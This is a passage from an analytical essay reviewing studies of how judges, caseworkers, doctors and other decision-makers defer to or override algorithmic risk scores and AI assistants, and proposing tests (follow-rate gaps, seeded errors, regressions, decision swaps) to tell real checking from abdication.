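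More deference might have done some good here. Judges who followed the recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, but defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the reluctant judges could follow the tool more often without harming public safety. This conclusion is about the quality of the tool's advice, and it would hold even if every judge had been equally reluctant.

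Kentucky and Virginia both had trouble getting judges to use their tools. Albright found that Kentucky's judges often demanded money bail against the recommendation. Virginia introduced a tool in 2003 that recommends alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes a study of the Virginia tool by the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac. The study found that judges frequently overrode the recommendations and that the tool's influence declined over the years. If the tool ever reduced disagreement among judges, at least part of that effect probably faded too.

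Judges can override a tool and still agree with one another. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges departed from the tool in predictable ways. Offenders' age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, and Black offenders received longer ones. If most judges shared these tendencies, forcing them to follow the tool would have changed a common bias rather than removed noise.

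In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. In the first randomised field trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time, but made errors at about the same rate as they did without it. That agreement may mean little if judges would have made most of the same decisions anyway. The review is also only partly reassuring, because nearly all the research concerns American courts, and most of the tools are simple checklists that give a judge a number or a label, whereas an AI model that drafts a whole decision may be much harder to ignore.

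### Caseworkers who set the score aside

Child welfare workers can look at a risk score in every case and hardly use it. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings at which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of possible maltreatment. The county had randomly given some teams access to a new risk score from 1 to 20. Those teams discussed each report and reached a view, then looked at the score before making their final decision.

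When the score matched their view, the caseworkers noted the agreement and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question such a score. They found mid-range scores useless because they had to decide either to investigate or not. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for example by suggesting that the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or did not account for the latest incident. The second objection was correct, since the tool did not use the current report. One caseworker said of the score that "for the most part it doesn't change what I think."

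Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed a decision. In both, the team had decided not to investigate but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16 or 20. Across the referrals, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision.

These caseworkers clearly did not hand their decisions over to the score, but it could not have made them much more consistent either, because most had made up their minds before they saw it. Showing it last protected their independent judgment. The tool was also new and the staff knew little about how it worked, so they might have relied on it more later. The researchers could not follow individual caseworkers across meetings, so the transcripts cannot show how much any two of them would have disagreed.

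Scores had more influence in Northampton County. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals there. When supervisors could see a risk score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. They treated lower-risk children much as before, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Like the teams in Douglas County, these supervisors seem to have acted mainly on extreme scores. If an aid works this way, people may come to agree about a few alarming cases but disagree as much as before about ordinary ones, so average disagreement across all cases would barely change.

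### AI assistants in court

Courts have recently begun to give judges assistants based on large language models, which can research the law and draft text as well as predict risk. The largest experiment so far took place in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash worked with the country's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani statutes and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

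Judges with the specific training used the assistant about four times as much as those with the general course. They used it mainly to clarify points of law and help with drafting. Districts where more judges had the assistant and the specific training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing stayed the same or improved a little.

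We can't tell from these findings whether the judges differed less from one another. The court records Mehmood and colleagues used for resolved cases are district totals, which don't show differences between individual judges. A slight fall in appeals doesn't settle this either. People who lose a case may appeal less often because the decision is better, or because a more polished judgment makes them think they would lose again.

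The experiment would be an excellent setting for measuring disagreement. It assigned the assistant to judges at random, so researchers could give the same case files to judges from all three groups and compare how often two judges in each group reach different results. They would also need to check whether the answers are correct, because hundreds of judges who put the same legal question to one assistant may all repeat the same mistake.

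The Colorado trial of an AI tool for unemployment claims is still the closest thing to such a measurement for a language model. It found a tentative sign of less variance between adjudicators.

Courts in the Chinese city of Shenzhen reported 50% more cases per judge in 2025. Judges could have raised this figure by checking AI drafts against the file and finishing sooner, or by signing the drafts unread. Easier cases or more settlements would also raise it. In many Chinese courts, software also flags judgments that differ from earlier rulings, so a judge can save time by ruling in a way that avoids a flag.

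Deciding more cases can also make judges look more consistent than they are. When each judge decides 50% more cases, the part of the spread due to luck shrinks by about 18%.

### How often has anyone shown a fall?

Anderson and colleagues' study remains the strongest evidence that differences between deciders fell after an aid was introduced. That aid was a set of binding rules, and the differences returned when the rules became advisory. The Allegheny County evaluation directly tested whether advisory scores reduced differences, but it had too few screeners to tell. Most other researchers have asked whether decisions became more accurate, more lenient, fairer between racial groups or faster.

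Decision aids may reduce disagreement even though evidence is lacking. Many agencies already hold the records needed to check, and sometimes an accident provides a good comparison. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large US county where, because of a technical problem, child protection staff could see a risk score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Their data cover about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023. In an office like this, researchers could compare how much investigation rates vary among the same screeners in the mornings and in the afternoons. The office's other policies would be the same at both times of day, which would avoid the main difficulty in Allegheny County. The comparison would still measure only the spread in rates, so the agency would also have to give several screeners the same files, with and without the score.

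## Do people who follow a tool still catch its mistakes?

Following a tool does little harm if people still notice when it is wrong. Researchers can rarely observe this in real cases, because nobody can ethically plant a false risk score in a report of child abuse. But software sometimes malfunctions by itself, and court records sometimes let researchers determine later whether overrides helped.

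### A hotline that displayed wrong scores

One such fault affected the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which shows the county's call screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. After the tool's launch in August 2016, some database queries returned zero instead of a family's actual history, so a parent with several earlier reports could look like one with none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were too low and others too high.

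*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the score each screener saw with the score the tool should have displayed. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. Screeners who simply obeyed the tool would have investigated reports with the same displayed score equally often, whatever the correct score was.

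Screeners who ignored the tool would have produced the same pattern, but these screeners' decisions did move towards its recommendations. The later, fuller version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, compares 12,680 reports from before the launch with 10,946 from after it. Of the reports that should have carried the tool's flag for investigation by default, screeners investigated 65% before the launch and 77% afterwards. For all other reports, the share fell from 61% to 49%. Investigations also became somewhat more productive, with the share that led to services for the family or reopened an earlier case rising from 25% to 33%.

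This combination suggests that the tool made screeners more consistent. The score gave every screener the same summary of hundreds of records, which could bring their views of each family closer together, but the call and the file could still change their decisions. If the screeners had simply deferred to the tool, their decisions would also have moved towards it, but they would have followed wrong scores as readily as right ones.

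However, this evidence describes the screeners only as a group. If some of them obeyed the score and the rest ignored it, their combined decisions would also move towards the tool and respond to its errors. This is a real possibility, since another study of a child abuse hotline found that junior workers followed the scores more closely than experienced ones. To rule it out, researchers would have to check whether the same individuals both moved towards the tool and responded to its errors.

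The researchers did not measure how often two screeners would disagree. The direct test of consistency in Allegheny County had too few screeners to show whether they had become more consistent, and investigation rates alone cannot show this.

Families whose scores were too low because of the fault were also in more trouble than families with the same correct score and no error. When screeners sent them for investigation, social workers were more likely to offer services or reopen a case. The screeners were therefore responding to real danger, but they may have heard about it in the call without suspecting that the score was wrong. Most of the errors were also small. Among families who should have had a flag, only about 10% had a score that was off by more than 5 points.

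Screeners may have been worse at resisting false alarms. They need a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report without an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 66% of all flagged reports and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which suggests that they caught some of the errors. But Fogliato and colleagues compared the wrongly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones and estimated that a false flag more than doubled the odds of an investigation. These findings could both be true if the flag influenced screeners but they didn't always follow it. Only 41 reports in the later analysis had a false flag, and a percentage based on so few has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

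Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but they became more lenient when a recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly too low. People may therefore catch a tool's errors in one direction and miss them in the other, so an agency would need to test both.

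De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest why the Allegheny screeners did fairly well. The screeners heard the call, which the tool did not use, and could look up the correct records themselves. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. People hired since then may never have practised reading a file without a score beside it.

### Bail judges who override

The evidence is much less favorable for judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who see a risk score and a recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured whether the judges' overrides reduced misconduct.

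A judge may override the algorithm only because she is more lenient, which is a difference in policy and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The researchers ask how many would have done so if she had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If the answer is 12, her choices added two cases of misconduct, and if it is 16, they prevented two.

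The judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimate this using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Every judge sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release almost everyone below a given risk score. The researchers look at how misconduct changes from stricter to more lenient judges and extend the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases the whole group. Without the information from random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

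An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience and political affiliations, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have been set apart by their use of outside information, meaning relevant facts about a case that are available to the decider but not to the aid. In a survey, they put more weight than their colleagues did on defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, and far less on demographic factors such as race.

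Court records support this account. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a poor guide to risk, and too little to warnings that pretrial officers had added to the file. After a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they also detained more low-risk people, with no detectable change in misconduct. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein would call this occasion noise.

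All of these judges exercised their own judgment, and most got worse results than the algorithm would have alone, so frequent overrides are poor evidence that people are catching mistakes. But the estimates are net figures. A judge who makes 10 corrective overrides and 15 harmful ones counts as worse than the algorithm, even though she caught 10 of its errors. The study also compares judges who have the algorithm with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't show whether the judges decided better or worse before they had it.

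### The case for deferring to a better tool

If overrides mostly add error, people should make fewer of them. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the city could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions. At the judges' existing release rates, their results imply an average of about 24 fewer cases of misconduct for every 1,000 defendants released. Judges who used the same cut-off would also be consistent with one another if they deferred to the tool.

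A blanket rule against overrides would waste the skill of the judges who beat the algorithm, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single override policy suits every judge. A court could teach the other judges which outside information to use, or let only judges with a good record depart from the recommendation. The second option would be hard to apply fairly, because a court needs many cases per judge to distinguish skill from luck, and a new judge has no record.

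If an agency has told its staff to follow a tool, or has made departures too rare to matter, it should stop citing the person who makes the final decision as a safeguard, as agencies often do. It then needs another check, such as regular retests of the tool. Many courts should arguably concede this already, even where judges are free to depart from the tool, because a judge whose overrides are no better than chance provides little protection against its everyday errors.

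A judge who overrides the tool might still be valuable if it broke. The bail algorithm worked normally during the study, so the study didn't test how the judges would respond to a fault like the one in Allegheny County. Suppose deference prevents 24 cases of misconduct per 1,000 releases while the tool works, but leads to 50 more while it is broken, because nobody overrides it. Deference then prevents more misconduct than it causes as long as the tool is broken less than about a third of the time. If a fault would lead to 500 more cases, the limit drops to about 5%. The argument for deference is strongest where faults are mild or an agency can find them quickly by other means.

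### Do offenders do better when judges follow the advice?

A study of sentencing in Virginia seems to strengthen the case for deferring to a tool. Yi-Jen Ho, a management scholar, examined more than 50,000 convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny in the state, where a tool recommends alternatives to jail for low-risk offenders. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, about 14% of offenders reoffended when the judge accepted the recommendation, compared with 25.7% when the judge jailed them instead. Ho concludes that following the tool reduces both incarceration and reoffending.

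But judges choose which recommendations to reject. They see the offender in court and may know about threats, addiction or a chaotic home that the tool did not consider. If they jail the people who worry them most, those people will reoffend more often even if jail makes no difference.

Suppose the tool recommends alternatives to jail for 1,000 offenders, and judges follow the advice for 700 and jail the other 300. Later, 98 of the 700 reoffend (14%), as do 77 of the 300 (25.7%). Two explanations fit these rates equally well. One is that all 1,000 started with the same 14% risk and jail raised it for the 300, in which case following the tool would have prevented 35 of the 77 repeat offences. The other is that the judges correctly picked out the 300 riskiest people and jail had no effect on them, in which case following the tool would have prevented none, and the judges had spotted something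 it missed.

Adjusting statistically for an offender's age and record would only partly help, because it can't account for things judges saw but nobody recorded. Where courts assign cases at random, a better approach is to compare judges instead of offenders. Judges who usually follow the tool and judges who seldom do should then receive similar offenders. If all the offenders assigned to judges who usually follow the tool, jailed or not, reoffended less often than all those assigned to the other judges, that would be much stronger evidence that following its advice helps.

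Judges in Virginia cannot have based every departure from the tool's advice on risk, and some departures probably added bias. Ho found that when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges were more likely to refuse it to Black offenders than to similar white ones, and that Black offenders' jail terms were about a month longer on average. Ho proposes that judges pause and reconsider whenever they depart from the advice. That might prevent some unfair sentences, but it would also make disagreeing more trouble than agreeing, even when the judge is right.

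### Two trials of a pretrial score

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who sees a recommendation. They did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime and comes with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial.

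The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases where the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% where the judge could. So the judge would have agreed with the tool most of the time anyway, and seeing the recommendation added only 5.6 percentage points. Agreement rose from 43% to 52% when the tool recommended cash bail, and from 85% to 89% when it recommended release without cash bail.

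The extra agreement did not make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as wrong if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releases someone without bail who then misbehaves. They also found no clear sign that the recommendations made the judge better at choosing when to override them. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but some evidence that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

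More deference would probably have made matters worse here. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the Dane County tool alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge, working without it, imposed it in 25%. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues appears to contradict this estimate because it addressed a different question. Angelova and colleagues first adjusted their algorithm to be exactly as lenient as each judge. The Dane County tool might also have done better after such an adjustment. A tool can rank people well by risk and still give bad advice because its designers put the cut-off in the wrong place.

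A larger Utah trial of the same score found a similar shift in behaviour. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from written files, without a hearing. Its figures imply that judges' decisions matched the tool's advice in 42% of cases when they couldn't see it and 48% when they could. The judges remained much harsher than the tool. When it recommended release without cash bail, they agreed 20% of the time if they couldn't see the recommendation and 28% if they could.

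Whether the Utah judges' overrides were mistakes depends partly on values. Imai and colleagues calculate that the decisions made with the tool look better the more harm one attributes to cash bail itself. Someone who thinks bail costs a defendant little may prefer the decisions judges made without the tool. Neither trial can settle whether the score made judges more consistent with one another. In Dane County it could not have done, since the experiment covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?*

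### A score that redirected attention

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that used past records to predict whether the child would enter foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams looked up the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

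Children in the group with the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries (p = 0.068). Their average on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046), and the share with extremely high values on this index was 60% lower, at about 0.6% rather than 1.5%. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the main ones are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Grimon and Mills also chose the six kinds of visit before the trial but had not planned the index or the analysis of extreme cases.

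The teams did not achieve this by following the score. They investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they had it, and they were no more likely to investigate children with high scores when they could see them. Measuring only how closely decisions matched the score would have suggested that the tool had no effect. Likewise, researchers in the earlier Douglas County study found no significant association between a similar score and caseworkers' decisions, but the score might still have influenced which high-scoring families the caseworkers chose to investigate.

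Grimon and Mills give several reasons to think this happened in their trial. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm later. The agency had not sent an investigator to these families, so the most likely explanation is that the teams had become better at recognising which children were safe. Among the children they did investigate, social workers found injuries almost twice as often.

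The clearest evidence about overrides comes from children who scored the maximum of 20 but whom the teams decided not to investigate. These children later suffered almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average when the team had not seen the score, but only about 0.1 more when it had (p = 0.070). Teams that saw the score still declined to investigate many families with high scores, but they seem to have chosen the right ones more often.

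The teams' written notes suggest how the score helped. When teams saw it, they were slightly more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to distinguish new events from a family's past. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more time for the current allegation, which the teams knew the tool did not use. The benefits were concentrated in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. But the changes in wording were small, and the researchers can't rule out that seeing a score, whatever its value, mainly reminded teams to think about family history.

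Grimon and Mills tested whether the county would have done better to let the score decide, by imagining a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed that losing the investigation would do no harm to children whom workers had investigated but the rule would have left out, which favours the rule. Even so, the teams with the score did at least as well as the rule unless an investigation prevents an implausibly large amount of harm. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not prove that the teams were better. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm for those children.

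## Which tests tell a consistency gain from abdication?

Hospital records later showed which children had come to harm, so Grimon and Mills could tell that the Colorado teams were still judging each report. Few agencies can check their decisions against such a clear outcome. A benefits office, for example, may never learn whether a claim it refused was valid, but it can examine its own decisions more closely and test its officers on cases whose answers it already knows.

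A useful test has to give different results in the two imaginary offices that share an aid. The aid is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases. Officers in the checking office accept all its correct advice and catch half of its errors, while officers in the deferring office accept everything.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of recommendations that officers reject. It is the easiest figure to collect because the software already logs it. The rate is 5% in the checking office and zero in the deferring office, so at first it seems to distinguish the two.

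Suppose the head of the deferring office, worried by its zero override rate, tells officers to reject one recommendation in twenty. In every 100 cases, an officer who picks them at random will reject, on average, 0.5 wrong recommendations and 4.5 right ones. She accepts the aid's other 9.5 errors and adds 4.5 of her own, making 14 errors, compared with 10 when she accepted everything. Her override rate now matches the checking office's, but she makes nearly three times as many errors as its officers do.

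A low override rate doesn't prove abdication. If the aid erred in only one case in 100, a person who caught every error and overrode nothing else would override just 1% of its recommendations. Angelova and colleagues also found that the bail judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as those who did worse.

The acceptance rate is still informative when it is extremely high. If an agency knows that its aid errs in a tenth of cases, and an officer has accepted 500 recommendations in a row, the officer has accepted about 50 mistakes.

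### The follow-rate gap

A better measure is the follow-rate gap, which is how often deciders follow the aid when it is right minus how often they follow it when it is wrong. The gap is 50 points in the checking office (100% minus 50%) and zero in the deferring office (100% minus 100%). It is also zero for the officer who rejects recommendations at random, because she follows 95% of both the right and the wrong ones.

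To calculate the gap, an agency needs cases with known answers, including enough cases where the aid was wrong. If people dispute the answers, the gap is only as reliable as the answer key.

The table adds an officer who ignores the aid and errs on 20 cases, as everyone did before the aid arrived. Each case has two possible results, and her errors are independent of the aid's. The last column compares each officer with a colleague who behaves the same way.

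| Officer | Overrides per 100 cases | Errors | Follow-rate gap | Disagreements with a similar colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the advice | 5 | 5 | 50 points | 5 |
| Overrides 5% at random | 5 | 14 | 0 | About 10 |
| Defers | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the aid | 26 | 20 | 60 points | 32 |

The officer who ignores the aid has the largest gap. She agrees with the aid in 80% of the cases it gets right, because she gets 80% of them right herself, and in 20% of the cases it gets wrong, because she makes the same mistake in 20% of them. A large gap therefore shows that someone is judging the cases, but to tell whether the aid has helped, the agency also needs to know whether disagreement fell.

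It should calculate the gap for each officer separately. If half the officers in a large office deferred and half ignored the aid, the average gap would be 30 points, and two randomly chosen officers would disagree on about 21 cases instead of 32. The office would seem modestly more consistent, though nobody was checking the aid's advice.

Measuring accuracy can't replace measuring the gap. If officers who check the aid's recommendations also reject 5 correct ones, they are no more accurate than officers who defer, but the checking officers' gap is still about 44 points.

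People can agree with an AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong without checking its advice carefully. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled, the averages imply that people ended up agreeing with the AI in about 82% of the cases where it was right and 55% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 27 points. But their first answers, given without its advice, already matched the AI's in about 73% and 43% of these cases, a gap of 29 points. Nearly all of the final gap came from people's own ability to do the task.

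A stricter version counts only the cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong, so this gap was just 14 points. This version better measures how well people judged the advice, but it requires a record of their first answers.

Berger and colleagues also use signal detection theory to separate two causes of a small gap. People may be unable to tell good advice from bad, or they may be able to but still follow nearly all of it or nearly none. The measure of this ability, d′, is zero for someone who can't tell them apart at all. Switch rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43, which is low, and also show a general reluctance to switch.

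The gap mixes these two things. With a d′ of 0.43, someone who follows about half of all conflicting advice would have a gap of 17 points, while someone who follows more than 90% of it would have a gap of about 6. An agency that finds a small gap should therefore calculate d′ as well. Officers who can't recognise bad advice need better information or training, while those who recognise it but rarely act on it may need more time or an easier way to disagree.

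*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends the same separation, because two ways of presenting an AI's output can lead to equal performance but different kinds of error. It also reports that subject expertise did not protect people from this.

### Planting errors

An aid that errs in a tenth of cases makes only 40 mistakes in 400, and to find them the agency would have to establish the right answer in all 400. It can avoid most of this work by inserting wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, into cases whose answers it already knows. An officer in the checking office should catch about 20 of 40 seeded errors, and one in the deferring office should catch none.

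Forty seeds are enough to tell these two officers apart. If an officer catches 20 of 40, the 95% range for her true catch rate is about 35% to 65%. If she catches none, her true rate is probably below about 7.5%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of attempts. An officer whose true rate was 7.5% would miss all 40 about 4% of the time.

But 40 seeds are too few to rank officers whose catch rates are closer. If one catches 24 and another 16, the difference could be luck. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within 5 percentage points would take about 385 seeds. If the agency replaced only one recommendation in 50, an officer would have to decide 2,000 cases to see 40 seeds.

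Biro and colleagues used this method in 2025 to test 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician saw 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether the errors remained in the replies the physicians chose to send. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of them, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports, and did about equally badly on omissions and factual mistakes.

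This result is worrying for the group, but it is weak evidence about any one physician, since someone who catches 30% of such errors would miss all four about 24% of the time. The study offered 80 chances to catch an error, but they came from only four erroneous drafts, so physicians might do much better or worse on other mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a suggested category for each of 50 mammograms. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves but told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product. They made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5%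 for the most experienced.

These figures set a minimum for the follow-rate gap, since a reader who rated a mammogram correctly had not followed a wrong suggestion. The gap was at least 28 points among the most experienced readers and at least 6 among the moderately experienced, but it could have been zero among the inexperienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong 12 times in 40, and readers who notice so many errors might check more carefully than they would if errors were rare.

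Software at many airport checkpoints projects images of weapons or bombs into the X-rays of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices them. Real threats are so rare that officers get worse at spotting them, so the images also give them practice. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results until the sample is large enough to assess an individual officer, and drawing the images from a large collection that represents the items officers need to find. Some projected images look artificial, which can make them easier to spot and inflate an officer's score.

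For an AI aid, the agency could plant errors copied from mistakes the aid has made. It should tell officers that it plants errors, but not where. The software must reveal each planted error before the decision takes effect, or a claimant could lose her benefits because of the test.

The agency should also give the same cases to officers who see no recommendation, because officers would get some of them wrong even without the aid. In the imaginary offices, an officer working alone would correctly decide 8 of the 10 cases the aid gets wrong, but officers in the checking office correctly decide only 5, so even they sometimes follow the aid when they would have been right without it.

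### Facts the aid cannot see

Seeded errors test officers on cases that the agency has prepared. The agency can also test whether officers still use outside information by looking only at ordinary decisions, without knowing the right answers.

Suppose the aid reads the claim form but not the doctors' letters that some claimants send by post. The agency can describe each officer's decisions with a simple regression:

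chance of a grant = baseline + b × aid's score + c × letter + officer effect

Here b measures how strongly decisions follow the aid's score, and c measures how much a supportive letter raises the chance of a grant. The officer effect is how much more or less generous one officer is than the average. The agency fits the equation twice, once to claims decided before the aid arrived and once to claims decided afterwards. The earlier claims had no scores at the time, so the agency has to run the aid on the old forms.

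If the aid produced a consistency gain, the officer effects shrink but the letter still matters. If the officers abdicated, both shrink. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Before the aid | Checking office afterwards | Deferring office afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of a supportive letter on the chance of a grant | 30 points | 27 points | 0 |
| Average difference between two officers | 15 points | 3 points | 0 |

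The test needs a lot of data. If each period has 1,000 claims and 100 of them come with a letter, the estimated change in the letter's effect has a margin of error of about 15 points. The agency could detect a fall from 30 points to zero, but not a fall from 30 to 20.

The test also depends on choosing a fact that clearly ought to affect the decision. If an aid stopped bail judges from giving too much weight to an out-of-state address, the address's smaller effect would be an improvement. Someone other than the officer should record the fact, in case officers who stop reading letters also stop logging them. The fact also should not overlap much with the information the aid uses. If officers used to treat a letter as a sign of serious illness, and the aid now reports the illness directly, the letter could properly count for less.

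The officer effects in this equation capture only level noise. To measure pattern noise as well, an agency with enough data should let b and c vary between officers and check whether that variation also shrinks.

### Swapping doctors' decisions

When outcomes are known, a related test can show whether people's outside information makes them more accurate, without anyone having to name that information beforehand. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) pair cases that have identical algorithm inputs, then swap the expert's two decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If the expert knows nothing beyond those inputs, the swapped decisions should be as accurate as the real ones, on average. If swapping usually makes the decisions less accurate, the expert was using information the algorithm lacks.

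Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard risk score uses nine facts about such patients, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, but omits others that a doctor might learn by asking, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. The researchers counted patients as needing hospital care if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and were readmitted within 30 days.

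The doctors did badly on simple accuracy. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been correct 79% of the time, but it would have missed 27% of the patients who needed care, while the doctors missed about 1%. A cutoff of 1 would have missed 2% of them and still been correct 60% of the time.

The swaps showed that the doctors knew something the score did not capture. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values on all nine facts, the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need care. The doctors admitted the right patient in 42 of those 44 pairs, which would almost never happen by chance. With only 100 pairs, they chose correctly in five and incorrectly in one, which could have been luck (p = 0.061).

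An algorithm can beat people on average and still lack information that they have. Removing the doctors would have discarded that information, even though the doctors admitted many patients who could have gone home.

The deferring office would fail this test. If officers always follow the aid, and the aid treats identical inputs identically, both claims in every pair get the same decision and swapping changes nothing. In the checking office, the test will detect the officers' contribution if they catch errors by reading letters that the aid can't see. It will miss cases where they notice that the aid has misapplied a rule to facts on the form, because the claims are matched partly on the form. An agency can fix this by matching claims on the aid's score alone, which Alur and colleagues treat as a special case of their method. The test then shows whether the officers' decisions add anything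 to the score, whatever information the officers use.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that a decision can change the outcome. If hospital care prevents a death, the patient may look like someone who never needed care. Close matches are also hard to find when an algorithm uses hundreds of inputs. The study covered only one period, so it doesn't show whether the risk score had weakened or improved doctors' judgment. To find that out, an agency would have to run the test on decisions from before and after it introduced an aid.

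Angelova and colleagues made a similar comparison for bail judges. They built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts available to both the judges and the original tool. The skilled judges did better than this model of their decisions, which suggests that the outside information they used was valuable, while the weaker judges did worse, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

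*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses the idea to divide the work between people and an algorithm. The method groups cases that the algorithm can't tell apart, then finds the groups in which human judgment improves the algorithm's predictions. An agency could ask its officers to spend most of their time on those groups.

### Asking for a judgment first

An agency can also ask officers to record a decision before they see the aid's recommendation, so that it knows who changed their mind and in which direction. In the imaginary offices, an officer's first answer would differ from the aid's in 26 of 100 cases. The aid is right in 18 of these and the officer in 8. The deferring officer switches in all 26. The checking officer switches in 21 and keeps the first answer in the other 5, where it is correct.

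However, people who have written down an answer tend to keep it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven of them saw the AI's findings together with the image. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first and could revise them after seeing the AI's. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI had disagreed.

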